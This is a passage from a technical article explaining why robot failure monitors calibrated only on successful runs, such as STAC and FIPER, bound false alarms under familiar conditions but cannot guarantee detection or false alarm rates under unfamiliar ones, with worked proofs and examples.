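# Why failure detectors calibrated only on successful runs cannot guarantee performance in unfamiliar conditions

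## Failure detection from successful runs, and the claim about its limits

Failure detection, in robotics, means recognising while a robot is still working that it will not complete its task. The usual tool is a monitor, a program that runs beside the robot's controller, computes a number from what has happened so far, and raises an alarm when the number gets too high. The alarm can stop the robot, call a person or switch to a safer routine. Designers build many of these monitors without any examples of failure. They record successful runs, check how high the number gets, and set the alarm level near the top of that range.

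The method has a mathematical guarantee that limits false alarms as long as the robot operates under the same conditions as in the recorded successful runs. Robots do not stay under those conditions for long. According to the designers of one such monitor, the guarantee no longer holds once conditions change, and nothing can replace it without further assumptions or data.

### Learned policies and their failures

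A policy is the controller that maps what a robot observes, such as camera images and joint positions, to its next actions. In a learned policy, a neural network does the mapping. The most relevant training method here is imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations. The set can be small. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to close a box from 50 demonstrations and another to push a chair under a table from 15, which they extracted from videos of people doing it.

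Both are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a plausible sequence of actions. Because the start is random, the same observation can lead to different actions. This is often harmless, since there may be two good ways round an obstacle, but it makes the robot's behaviour harder to judge from outside. Vision-language-action models, which are related but larger, also take instructions in words.

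All of them can fail when conditions differ from the training data. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports that changes in the shape, position and look of objects, the lighting, and the phrasing of the instruction disrupt even the most capable vision-language-action models. Designers may be unable to anticipate the resulting failures. *SAFECAST* (August 2026) likewise describes such policies as capable but still sensitive to shifts between testing and use.

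A run (also called a trajectory or rollout) is one attempt at a task from start to end. Agia and colleagues define a failed run as one in which the task is incomplete when time runs out. In their box task, for example, two mobile robot arms have 24 seconds to close all three lids. A run that goes wrong but recovers in time therefore counts as a success. *FailureSpot* (2026), which labels individual moments as well as whole runs, puts these recovered successes in a separate group.

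A monitor trained to recognise failures needs examples of them, which are hard to collect. Imitation learning does not supply any, because its demonstrations are successes by design. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that producing failures on purpose puts the robot and its surroundings at risk, and they consider the range of possible failures too wide for anyone to label. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe how one policy failed in several ways at the simple task of placing a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, came to rest on the peg at one of several tilts, or never left the table. A classifier trained on some of these failures may miss the others.

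Failure data are scarce, but a laboratory can gather them on tasks it has already set up. The three policies in *FailureSpot* each made 500 runs and succeeded in 81.4%, 61.4% and 53.8% of them, leaving 93, 193 and 231 failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector calibrated on 158 to 209 labelled runs, of which 92 to 120 were failures. But a laboratory cannot gather in advance a representative sample of the failures that will occur under conditions nobody has thought of, which are the failures a monitor is most needed to detect.

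### Score, threshold, alarm

A success-only detector is a failure detector whose score and threshold come only from successful runs. The score is a number computed from the run so far, and higher values are treated as a sign of failure. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold. A good running example is STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024.

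STAC relies on the way many modern policies generate actions in batches. The box-closing policy generates its next 16 actions each time it takes in a new observation. The robot carries out four of them, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the policy generates 16 more. Two successive batches therefore overlap on 12 actions. The two versions of those 12 actions should be similar when a run is going normally, but they will not be when the policy is switching erratically between incompatible courses of action.

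Comparing just one sequence with the next would give a poor measure, since randomness alone can make them differ, and so can a harmless choice between two good routes. STAC instead draws many sequences from the policy at each step (32 for the box, 256 for tasks with more ways to succeed) and measures the distance between the two collections, treated as probability distributions. The score at time *t* is the running total of these distances:

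η_t = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j

Here D₁ is the distance between the first and second sets of planned actions over the stretch they share, D₂ is the distance between the second and third, and so on up to the latest comparison, D_j. The score is the sum of these distances, so it reflects both a burst of inconsistency and a slight jitter that lasts the whole run. No distance is negative, so the score never falls, and a run that ends below the threshold was below it throughout.

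To set the threshold, the designers run the trained policy under conditions where they expect it to work, keep M successful runs as the calibration set, and record each run's final score. Agia and colleagues used 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real robot. The designers then choose δ (delta), the false alarm rate they are willing to accept, for example 0.05. In the formal version of the rule, the threshold γ is the calibration score at rank (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 50 runs and δ = 0.05, γ is the 49th score, so only one calibration run ended above it. The monitor then raises an alarm as soon as η_t exceeds γ.

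Setting a threshold by rank in this way is called conformal calibration. It keeps the probability of an alarm on a new successful run at or below δ, provided the new run comes from the same probability distribution as the calibration runs. Statisticians call this guarantee distribution-free because it holds whatever that distribution is.

The source of the calibration runs matters a good deal. Agia and colleagues removed by hand the runs in which the robot finished the task badly, for instance with jerky movements. If they had kept runs in which the robot damaged the lids while closing them, damaging lids would have counted as normal. They also tried calibrating on the training demonstrations to avoid recording separate runs, and false alarms rose significantly. They attribute this to a known weakness of imitation learning, which is that small errors take the policy into situations slightly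 different from those in the demonstrations. The threshold did not carry over from demonstrations to policy runs, even though both were successes at the same task.

STAC is one of many detectors built this way. Xu and colleagues train a model on the observations in successful demonstrations, score each new observation by how improbable it is under that model, and let the threshold vary over the course of a run. Römer and colleagues use two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty in the actions, and raise an alarm only if both are too high. The practice continues in *FailureSpot*, from September 2026, which sets its alarm band on held-out successful runs alone. A limit on what such calibration can guarantee applies to all of these detectors.

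### Four kinds of run

A run is in-distribution if it is drawn from the same probability distribution as the calibration runs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is drawn from a different one, for example because the objects, their positions or the lighting are new.

The literature uses the term "OOD" inconsistently. Agia and colleagues create OOD conditions by going beyond the variety in the policy's training demonstrations, which usually also means going beyond the calibration runs, but not always. Xu and colleagues sometimes apply the term to failures themselves, reasoning that a policy trained on successes has no failures in its training data. For judging a guarantee that comes from calibration, the right comparison is with the calibration runs, and it is best to keep a run's outcome separate from how familiar its conditions were.

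Keeping them separate gives four kinds of run, and Römer and colleagues sort their test runs the same way. The cases below come from two tasks. One is the box with three lids. In the other, from Xu and colleagues, a two-armed robot has to fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of a table.

| | The run succeeds | The run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar conditions** | Familiar success: the towel starts out flat, and the robot folds it twice and pushes it to the corner. There should be no alarm. | Familiar failure: the box is of a size the policy was trained on, but an arm collides with a lid and the box is still open after 24 seconds. There should be an alarm. |
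| **Unfamiliar conditions** | OOD success: the towel starts out crumpled, with a blue spatula lying next to it, and the robot folds it all the same. There should be no alarm. | OOD failure: the towel starts out crumpled, with the spatula next to it, and the robot botches the first fold. There should be an alarm. |

All four cases occur in practice. With the flat towel, the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 runs (96%) and failed in two. With the crumpled towel and the spatula, it succeeded in 58% of 50 runs, giving 29 OOD successes and 21 OOD failures. The box policy of Agia and colleagues succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes of familiar proportions and in 41% with boxes outside that range. Unfamiliar conditions made failure much more likely in both tasks, but a monitor that raised an alarm whenever conditions were unfamiliar would have interrupted 29 successful runs out of 50 in the towel task.

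Even the people who set up an experiment can find it hard to say which conditions are unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues report in their main text that crumpled towels appeared in less than about 15% of the training data, but in a figure caption for the same experiment they write that the training data contained none. The spatula was new according to both descriptions.

P is the distribution of in-distribution successes, from which the calibration runs are drawn. R is the distribution of OOD successes, and Q is the distribution of all failures, whether conditions are familiar or unfamiliar. A failure can start under the same conditions as the calibration runs, but it still belongs to Q because P contains only successes.

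The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm on a successful run. It means little unless we specify which successful runs, because the rate under P can be very different from the rate under R. The detection rate is the probability of an alarm on a failed run, and it similarly depends on which failures Q contains. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate.

Success-only detection depends on how the scores of these groups are ordered. Römer and colleagues expect scores to be lowest for familiar successes, the same or higher for OOD successes, clearly higher for familiar failures, and highest for OOD failures. If the scores do fall in that order, and the threshold happens to lie in the gap between successes and failures, the monitor works as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones. But the designer sets the threshold using only scores from familiar successes, which don't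 show where the other three groups' scores begin or whether there is a gap at all.

### The claim

Agia and colleagues prove the bound on STAC's false alarms in Appendix D of their paper. In their first remark after the proof, they write that their calibration does not guarantee that the monitor detects failures or that it stays silent on OOD successes. They say such guarantees are "not possible" without assumptions about how the OOD scenarios are distributed, or without failure data to calibrate on. They cite a source for this but do not prove it. Agia repeats the remark word for word in his March 2026 thesis.

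A distributional assumption is any assumption about how runs under new conditions are distributed. One example is that successful runs under new conditions score no higher than those under familiar conditions. Calibration runs alone cannot confirm such an assumption.

The claim has two halves. They concern different runs and different mistakes, so they need separate names.

- **The detection half.** Calibration on runs from P puts no lower limit on the detection rate under Q.
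- **The false-alarm half.** Calibration on runs from P puts no upper limit on the false alarm rate under R.

STAC could both miss failures and raise false alarms. In another of the simulated tasks, two robot arms have to cover an object with a cloth, and the policy tends to fail by letting go of the cloth too soon. It does so smoothly, with successive plans that agree with one another, so the running total stays low and the alarm may never sound. Agia and colleagues knew this and paired STAC with a vision-language model that checks video of the run for signs of progress, but they make no formal claim for the pair. A false alarm could occur if a box of odd proportions made the policy revise its plans more than usual. The total would pass γ and the monitor would stop the robot, even though the lids would have closed in time.

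The "not possible" claim must be limited to monitors that keep the false alarm rate under P at or below δ and still respond to what happens in a run. Otherwise, a useless monitor could meet either requirement alone. One that always sounds an alarm catches every failure, and one that never does has no false alarms under R or anything else.

The reason given for the detection half of the claim also concerns only assumptions about OOD scenarios, but detection can be a problem in familiar conditions too. The box policy failed in 9% of its runs with familiar boxes, and assumptions about unfamiliar conditions don't affect whether STAC catches those failures. Calibrating on successful runs doesn't guarantee that STAC will detect them either.

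Elsewhere, in discussing their method's limitations, Agia and colleagues write that guarantees on detecting failures "would require data of both successful and unsuccessful policy rollouts", without mentioning assumptions as an alternative. The thesis keeps this passage as well. Römer and colleagues similarly say that their bound measures how well their detector recognises successes, and that a matching result for failures would require failure data. Both statements are about detection and do not address what it would take to limit false alarms on OOD successes.

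The word "or" in the original remark is ambiguous. It could mean that a guarantee is out of reach only when assumptions and failure data are both missing, so having either might be enough, or that a guarantee requires both. The first reading is more natural because the remark presents the two as alternatives, but it does not settle which half of the claim each remedy addresses. Failure data are a sample from Q, or from some part of Q, while the false-alarm half is about R, which contains no failures. An assumption about OOD scenarios might concern R, the unfamiliar part of Q, or both. The remark leaves open whether either remedy is sufficient for both halves of the claim.

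## What the false alarm guarantee covers

STAC's calibration guarantees a limit on false alarms under familiar conditions. The proof takes only a few lines, and it shows how many calibration runs the guarantee requires, which published thresholds the guarantee doesn't cover, and what goes wrong when conditions change.

### The rank argument

Conformal calibration gives each successful run one score and places the threshold γ, counting from the lowest of the M scores, at rank

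k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Now suppose the robot completes one more successful run, with score s.

The proof assumes that the M + 1 runs are exchangeable, which means that their joint probability distribution stays the same if someone reorders them. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new run then differs from the others only in having come last, which tells us nothing about its score. The bound follows in four steps:

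1. Sort all M + 1 scores together. Because the runs are exchangeable, s is equally likely to land in any of the M + 1 positions.
2. An alarm requires s to exceed γ. At least k calibration scores then lie below s, so s is in position k + 1 or higher.
3. There are M + 1 − k such positions, so the probability of an alarm is (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1).
4. Since k is at least (M + 1)(1 − δ), this probability is at most δ.

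The argument assumes that no two scores are equal. Ties can only make alarms rarer, because the monitor does not raise an alarm when a score equals the threshold.

With 50 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, γ is the 49th-lowest score, so the alarm sounds only if the new run's score is one of the two highest of all 51. The chance of that is 2/51, or about 3.9%.

These steps don't depend on the shape of the distribution or on how well the score separates failures from successes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector for two-armed robots with several others, including one that assigns scores at random, for which the bound also holds.

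### From one score to a whole run

A monitor checks the robot many times during a run, and each check could raise a false alarm. In the box-closing task, STAC makes about 30 comparisons in 24 seconds. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 79% of successful runs would set off the alarm at least once. But the checks are related, since one jittery moment tends to follow another, and nobody knows in advance how strongly. Calibrating on one number per run avoids this problem because the guarantee then requires only that whole runs be exchangeable, and the moments within a run can be related in any way.

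The number chosen for each run must account for every alarm the monitor could raise during that run. STAC's running total never falls, so the probability of an alarm at any point equals the probability that the final score exceeds the threshold γ. The rank argument bounds this probability.

If a score can go down as well as up, the designer can use its highest value during the run instead. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a surgical robot. Its score measures how poorly the latest camera image fits a model of normal operation, given the preceding images and the robot's commands. Ward and colleagues also use each run's maximum, after smoothing the scores to reduce the effect of brief spikes.

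A constant threshold is crude when normal scores change over the course of a run. Römer and colleagues observe that their scores are often lowest at the start, so a threshold set high enough for the highest scores in a successful run can miss a score that is unusually high for the first few seconds. The alternative is a threshold that varies with time, known as a functional band because it treats each run's scores as a curve.

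Xu and colleagues build such a band for their detector, FAIL-Detect, in this order:

1. They split the successful runs into two groups, A and B.
2. From group A they compute the average score μ(t) at each time t, and a scale w(t) that sets how much room the band allows at that time. The scale can be constant, or it can be wider where normal runs vary more.
3. For each run in group B they find the largest scaled deviation from the average. For an upper threshold, this is D = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t))/w(t).
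4. They set h at a high quantile of the D values and use μ(t) + h·w(t) as the threshold at time t.

A new run crosses this threshold at some time if and only if its own D exceeds h. Since D reduces the whole curve to one number, the rank argument applies again. The split into two groups is essential. The average and the scale come from group A alone, so the runs in group B and the new run are measured on the same footing. If the same runs supplied both the average and the deviations, those runs would lie closer to the average than a new run would.

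FIPER, the detector of Römer and colleagues, can use the same kind of bands. It raises an alarm only when both of its scores trigger one, so if each score has a false alarm rate of at most δ, the combination does too.

Raising an alarm when either of two detectors flags a run can produce more false alarms than using one detector, since the two false alarm rates can add up. Agia and colleagues combine STAC with their vision-language model this way. For familiar boxes, STAC alone raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs, the vision-language model alone in 11%, and the two combined in 14%. The rank argument bounds only STAC's false alarm rate, because the vision-language model has no calibrated threshold.

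### How many successful runs it takes

With M = 10 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, (M + 1)(1 − δ) is 10.45, which rounds up to 11. There is no 11th score, so the formal rule sets the threshold at infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. This keeps the false alarm rate below 5%, but the monitor also misses every failure.

The highest threshold that can be taken from the scores of 10 successful runs is their maximum, and a new successful run from the same distribution has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. No finite threshold taken from those scores can therefore guarantee a false alarm rate below 9.1%. In general, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed with M runs is 1/(M + 1), so a 5% rate requires at least 19 successful runs and a 1% rate at least 99.

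Huang and colleagues state this minimum and use 19 runs for each of four surgical tasks. Their threshold is the highest score reached in any of the 19 runs, so the average false alarm rate is 1/20, the 5% they chose. They then tested the detector on 80 further successes. It raised two false alarms (2.5%) with the camera on the robot's wrist and none with the fixed camera. These figures come from one trained model. Across four trainings that differed only in their random starting point, the false alarm rate averaged 4.7% with the wrist camera and 3.1% with the fixed camera.

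Published experiments on real robots often use fewer runs. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chair-pushing monitor on 10, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. That threshold can't be higher than the highest of the 10 scores, so the average false alarm rate is at least 9.1%, not the 5% a reader might expect from a 95th percentile. They observed one false alarm in 10 successful runs, which is consistent with a 9% rate, but 10 runs are far too few to distinguish 9% from 5%.

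Römer and colleagues also used 10 calibration runs for each real-world task and averaged their results over ten target levels from 1% to 10%. With a constant threshold, 10 runs are enough for only the 10% level. A band needs more data because only group B counts towards the minimum. If the designer splits 10 runs evenly, five remain for the rank argument, and the lowest attainable level is 1/6, or about 17%.

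The "+ 1" in the rank formula also matters with more data. Agia and colleagues describe the threshold as a plain 95% quantile in their main text but give the corrected rank in their appendix. With 50 runs, the plain quantile is the 48th-lowest score, the first with at least 95% of the scores at or below it. Using it as the threshold would give a false alarm rate of 3/51, or 5.9%, slightly above the target. The guarantee requires the 49th-lowest score.

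### An average over calibration sets

The 3.9% rate for 50 runs is an average over possible new runs and possible sets of calibration runs. A designer collects one calibration set and keeps it. If those 50 runs happen to be unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low, and the monitor will raise too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. Statisticians call the guarantee marginal because it averages over calibration sets. In a remark after their proof, Agia and colleagues give this as the reason STAC doesn't exactly meet its target in their tests. Depending on how they measured the distance between plans, STAC raised false alarms on 5% to 10% of successful runs with familiar boxes, and on 5% to 7% in the familiar version of the cloth task.

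For independent runs with no ties, the false alarm rate that a particular calibration set produces has a known distribution:

realised false alarm rate ~ Beta(M + 1 − k, k)

This holds because the fractions of P lying below each score are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of P. The realised rate is one minus the k-th smallest of these fractions, and it follows the Beta distribution. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) gives a result of this form for a self-driving car that watches for unusual pedestrian behaviour. The paper presents the same Beta distribution as the distribution of coverage, the probability of no alarm, but when scores are ranked from the lowest, it describes the false alarm rate.

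For 50 runs and δ = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(2, 49). Its mean is 2/51, as before, but 28% of calibration sets produce a false alarm rate above 5%, and 10% produce a rate above about 7.6%. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes with δ = 0.05.

| Calibration runs | Threshold | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the realised rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
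|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none available | – | – | – |
| 19 | highest score | 5.0% | 38% | 14% |
| 50 | 2nd highest | 3.9% | 28% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 5th highest | 5.0% | 44% | 2.4% |

More calibration runs make the false alarm rate less likely to be far from 5%, but it will still often be slightly above. With 100 runs, the expected rate is almost exactly 5%, so the actual rate exceeds 5% nearly half the time. The rate can also vary between tasks. Both of the wrist-camera false alarms in Huang and colleagues' results came from one task, where 2 in 20 runs raised one, and the other three tasks had none. With 19 calibration runs, a true rate above 10% on one task would not be surprising, but two false alarms are too few to establish it.

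Raising the threshold lets a designer limit the false alarm rate for the calibration set actually in use. If the threshold γ is the highest of M scores, the chance that the realised rate exceeds 5% is 0.95 to the power M. This chance falls below 5% once M reaches 59, so 59 successful runs give 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. Keeping the average rate across calibration sets at 5% takes only 19 runs. However, a failed run is less likely to cross the higher threshold.

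### Thresholds that the proof does not cover

Some detectors that use conformal calibration also use thresholds to which the rank argument doesn't apply. FIPER is the clearest case. Römer and colleagues prove the bound for a constant threshold and a band, but state that it does not extend to the third type they compare, a simpler time-varying threshold.

The paper's main text describes the simpler threshold as the 1 − δ quantile of the calibration scores at each moment. The appendix describes it as the average score at each moment plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with the multiple taken from the normal distribution. Both versions treat each moment separately, so the chances of a false alarm can add up over the run.

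FIPER's headline results use this third threshold, even though it lacks the guarantee, because it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and early warning. It caught 91% of failures, compared with 72% for the band and 59% for the constant threshold. It also raised false alarms on 35% of successful test runs, compared with 16% and 13%. Those runs include unfamiliar conditions, so these false alarm rates are not a fair test of the bound.

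FIPER also departs from the proof by calibrating on the same successful runs used to train the neural network behind one of its scores. A network tends to give lower scores to runs it was trained on than to new ones, which would put the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires separate sets, but report that sharing the runs worked well in practice. They suggest that separate sets might bring the false alarm rate closer to the target.

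The rank argument doesn't cover the threshold that Ward and colleagues use. To make the threshold depend less on which runs are chosen for calibration, they randomly split the available successes in half 32 times, compute a threshold each time, and average the results. The rank argument covers each of the 32 thresholds individually when the robot makes a new run, but their average need not fall at any particular rank. The average may well perform better than most of the individual thresholds, but showing that would require a different proof.

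### Whether an alarm means a failure

A false alarm rate of 5% means that 5% of successful runs set off the alarm. The share of alarms that are false is a different quantity, which depends on how often the robot fails. Agia and colleagues' bound therefore does not by itself support their conclusion that, if false alarms are rare, "any warnings are likely failures".

Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% and detects 90% of failures, and the robot makes 1,000 runs. If 10% of the runs fail, the monitor raises 90 alarms on the 100 failures and 45 on the 900 successes, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If only 1% fail, the same monitor raises 9 alarms on the 10 failures and about 50 on the 990 successes, so only 15% of its alarms are real. A person called to the robot would then usually find it working normally, and might well stop responding to alarms.

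In general, if p is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When d is 90% and f is 5%, real alarms outnumber false ones only if more than about 5.3% of runs fail. In the tests by Agia and colleagues, the policy failed more often than that with familiar boxes (9% of runs) and less often in the familiar version of the cloth task (2%). STAC caught all these failures, with false alarm rates of 6% for the box and 7% for the cloth. At those rates, about 62% of its alarms would be real for the box, but only about 23% for the cloth.

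The formula also contains the detection rate, which calibration on successes does not control. In the cloth task, STAC caught only 12% of failures across familiar and unfamiliar conditions combined. With that detection rate, a false alarm rate of 5% and a failure in one run out of ten, the share of alarms that are real drops from 67% to 21%. If the detection rate is no higher than the false alarm rate, an alarm is not evidence of failure.

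Lowering δ helps, but it takes more data. If 1% of runs fail and the monitor catches 90% of them, the false alarm rate must be 1/110 or lower for at least half of the alarms to be real. By the rank argument, guaranteeing that rate takes at least 109 successful calibration runs, and the higher threshold would probably reduce the detection rate below 90%.

In their appendix, Agia and colleagues instead conclude that warnings "likely correspond to an OOD scenario". The same arithmetic applies, with the share of unfamiliar runs in place of the share of failures. Failures do tend to be more common in unfamiliar conditions, which by itself makes an alarm more credible. But the calculation then also requires the false alarm rate on successful runs in unfamiliar conditions, and the bound applies only to those in familiar conditions.

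### The premise that new conditions break

The proof's only empirical assumption is that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. The first step uses this assumption to show that the new score is equally likely to take any position when ranked with the calibration scores. The remaining steps are counting arguments, which hold whatever the robot encounters.

An OOD success violates this premise. The M calibration runs come from P and the new run comes from R, so it now matters which run came last. The new score might almost always rank near the top, or almost always near the bottom, and we can't tell which from the calibration scores. More calibration runs don't help, because they only estimate the threshold for P more precisely. Some bounds still hold under a limited shift, but they require an assumption about how large the shift can be.

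The premise can also fail when the objects and the room are familiar. Ward and colleagues list hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave, and they expect a monitor in long use to need recalibration. The way designers select the calibration runs can also break the premise. Agia and colleagues removed jerky successes from the calibration set by hand, but in testing they counted any run that completed the task as a success. A jerky success in testing therefore does not come from the distribution used to set the threshold, and the 5% limit does not apply to it.

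## Why no detection rate can be guaranteed

Even if the premise of the false alarm guarantee holds perfectly for new successes, the calibration set contains no runs from Q, the distribution of failures. For any monitor whose false alarm rate under P is at most δ, there are possible failures that it catches at a rate of δ or less. Setting the threshold near the top of the successful scores is therefore not guaranteed to leave failures above it.

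### The proof

Let g(τ) be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at some point during run τ. This probability is an average over the calibration sets the designers might have collected, and over any random sampling inside the monitor. The argument has four steps:

1. The false alarm rate under P is the average of g(τ) over successes drawn from P. Calibration keeps this average at or below δ.
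2. If g(τ) were above δ for all successes, apart from a set with probability zero, the average would also be above δ. So the runs with g(τ) ≤ δ have positive probability under P. Call this set of runs A.
3. Let Q be any distribution of failures whose recordings all lie in A. One example is P itself, restricted to A.
4. The detection rate under Q is the average of g(τ) over runs drawn from Q. Every value in that average is at most δ, so the detection rate is at most δ.

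The proof assumes nothing about the score, the threshold rule or the number of calibration runs. It therefore applies equally to a running total, a time-varying band and a neural network trained on a million successful runs.

The set A can be large. If g averages 0.05 under P, at most 10% of successes can have an alarm probability of 0.5 or more. For the rest, which make up at least 90%, the detector would miss a failure with the same recording more than half the time.

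For STAC with 50 calibration runs, we can work out g exactly. A run triggers the alarm only if its final score exceeds at least 49 of the 50. If a fraction u of all successes score lower than the run does, then

g = u⁵⁰ + 50·u⁴⁹·(1 − u)

A failure that scores higher than 99% of successes sets off the alarm 91% of the time. If it scores higher than only 95% of successes, the detection rate drops to 28%, and at 90% it drops to 3.4%. A failure with the same score as a typical success (u = 0.5) has less than a one in a trillion chance of setting off the alarm.

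These figures are averages over calibration sets. Once the designers have collected one set and fixed γ, any failure that finishes at or below γ is certain to go unnoticed. If every failure finishes at or below γ, the detection rate is zero.

No monitor can guarantee a detection rate above δ, and even one that ignores the robot can reach δ. If it raises an alarm on a random 5% of runs, it catches 5% of failures, whatever Q is. Its worst-case detection rate is therefore higher than STAC's, which can be close to zero. Nobody would use the random monitor in practice, so the worst case is a poor way to choose between monitors, but a guarantee that assumes nothing about failures has to cover it.

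### Failures with ordinary or low scores

The detection rate depends heavily on where the failures' scores lie. Suppose, for example, that the scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the designer knows this exactly. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

If failures score 3 points higher on average than successes, with distribution N(3,1), the monitor catches 91% of them. If their scores have the same distribution as those of successes, it catches 5%. If they score 1 point lower on average, it catches 0.4%, so a success is about twelve times as likely as a failure to set off the alarm.

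STAC can give failures low scores, as in the cloth task. Agia and colleagues point out that a robot can also stall in place when its policy produces nearly constant outputs, or confidently put an object in the wrong place. The running total partly compensates for the small distances between plans in these failures, because a failed run continues until time runs out, while a successful one can end as soon as the task is done. Such a failure therefore adds up more distances than a success does, and STAC misses it only if those distances are small enough to offset the extra length.

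The designer could use a different alarm rule with the same 5% false alarm rate. The table compares the original rule with one that raises an alarm for unusually low scores and one that raises an alarm for unusually low or high scores.

| Scores of failures | Alarm above 1.645 | Alarm below −1.645 | Alarm beyond ±1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,1): much higher than successes | 91% | under 0.001% | 85% |
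| N(0,1): same as successes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| N(−1,1): lower than successes | 0.4% | 26% | 17% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5: close to average | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.009% |

Alarms at both extremes catch far more of the low-scoring failures but miss a few more of the high-scoring ones. They are also worse at catching failures whose scores stay unusually close to average. Someone who expected such failures could raise an alarm for scores in a narrow band around zero, but would then miss most of the others. All these rules have the same false alarm rate, and data from successes alone give no reason to prefer one.

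A detector's detection rate can change a lot while its false alarm rate stays low. Agia and colleagues tested STAC on a simulated task called PushT, varying how many planned actions the robot carried out before planning again. STAC's false alarm rate stayed below 5%, while its detection rate was 61% with two actions, 78% with four and 95% with eight. With only two actions between plans, the scene changes little, so even a failing policy's successive plans look alike.

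### A theorem about tests on a single sample

The same problem occurs with image models that learn the distribution of their training images and can assign a probability, or a probability density, to a new image. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher values to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Flagging images with low values as unfamiliar therefore does worse than random guessing in this case, as with the N(−1,1) failures.

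To explain such results, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, first ask what any detector could achieve. They treat detection as a statistical test on a single sample x. The test rejects or keeps the hypothesis that x came from P depending on the value of a statistic φ(x), which may use exact knowledge of P. The test's power, which corresponds to a monitor's detection rate, is the probability that it rejects this hypothesis when x came from another distribution.

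Their Proposition 1 assumes only that, with positive probability under P, the value of φ(x) leaves some doubt about which x produced it. There are then distributions different from P for which the test's power equals its false positive rate, so the test does no better than guessing.

The proof constructs such a distribution:

1. Draw x from P and compute φ(x).
2. Where several samples share that value, choose among them with different probabilities from those that P gives them. Call the resulting distribution Q.
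3. Q differs from P, but φ has the same distribution under both.
4. The test's decision depends only on φ, so it rejects equally often under P and Q, whatever rejection rule it uses.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that follow a normal distribution centred on the origin. The probability density of a point depends only on its distance from the centre. They reflect every point in the upper-left quarter into the lower left, and every point in the lower-right quarter into the upper right. This empties two quarters of the plane, which anyone looking at a plot of many points would notice. But each point is still the same distance from the centre, so a test that uses only the density of a single point can't detect the change.

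The same thing can happen with STAC's final score, which adds up about 30 distances in the box-closing task. A run with slight jitter throughout can have the same total as a smooth run with one large change of plan when an arm hits a lid. If failures and successes differed only in which distances made up their totals, STAC would raise alarms on both at the same rate.

The proposition and the proof with g(τ) overlap, but neither implies the other. Zhang and colleagues obtain a power exactly equal to the false positive rate at every threshold. Their proposition requires several samples to share a value of φ, which is almost always true when a monitor reduces a long recording to one number. The proof with g(τ) gives only an upper limit at the chosen δ, but it doesn't require shared values and allows for thresholds estimated from a finite calibration set.

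Both results start from a particular monitor and then find failures it misses. Neither provides a single distribution of failures that every monitor would miss, and another statistic might easily catch the failures that STAC misses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after specifying which distributions they are meant to detect.

Their theorem is also about recognising a different distribution, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It applies to failure detection because Q can be a distribution of failures.

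### If failures never look like successes

Both arguments use failures whose recordings could also have come from successful runs. An engineer might object that recordings of failures and successes never overlap, because a box with an open lid looks different from a closed one. P and Q would then have disjoint supports, where the support of a distribution is roughly the set of outcomes it can produce.

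The objection is weak for a monitor that has to act in time. An alarm is useful mainly before the run ends, when a run that will fail may still look exactly like one that will succeed. The policies act partly at random, so the same first five seconds can lead to either outcome. Even complete recordings of failed and successful runs can look the same if the sensors miss what went wrong, for instance when a lid looks shut from the camera's position but is slightly open on the far side.

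Detection isn't guaranteed even if no failure ever produces the same complete recording as a success and the monitor can wait until the run ends. Suppose there are 2N possible recordings, of which N, chosen at random, are successes and the other N are failures. P is uniform over the successes and Q is uniform over the failures, so their supports are disjoint. The designers know all this except which recordings are in which group. They collect M successful runs, with M smaller than N, and can build any monitor whose false alarm rate is at most δ for every possible split.

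The calibration runs identify at most M recordings as successes. They give no information about which of the remaining recordings are successes, so the detection rate is limited as follows:

1. For a given calibration set, let a be the monitor's average alarm probability over all recordings that do not appear in the set.
2. When the split is random, a failure is equally likely to be any of these unseen recordings. The detection rate, averaged over splits, is therefore the average of a.
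3. A new success repeats a calibration recording with probability at most M/N. Otherwise, it too is equally likely to be any of the unseen recordings. The false alarm rate, averaged over splits, is therefore at least (1 − M/N) times the average of a.
4. The false alarm rate is at most δ for every split, so the average of a is at most δ/(1 − M/N). At least one split has a detection rate no higher than this average.

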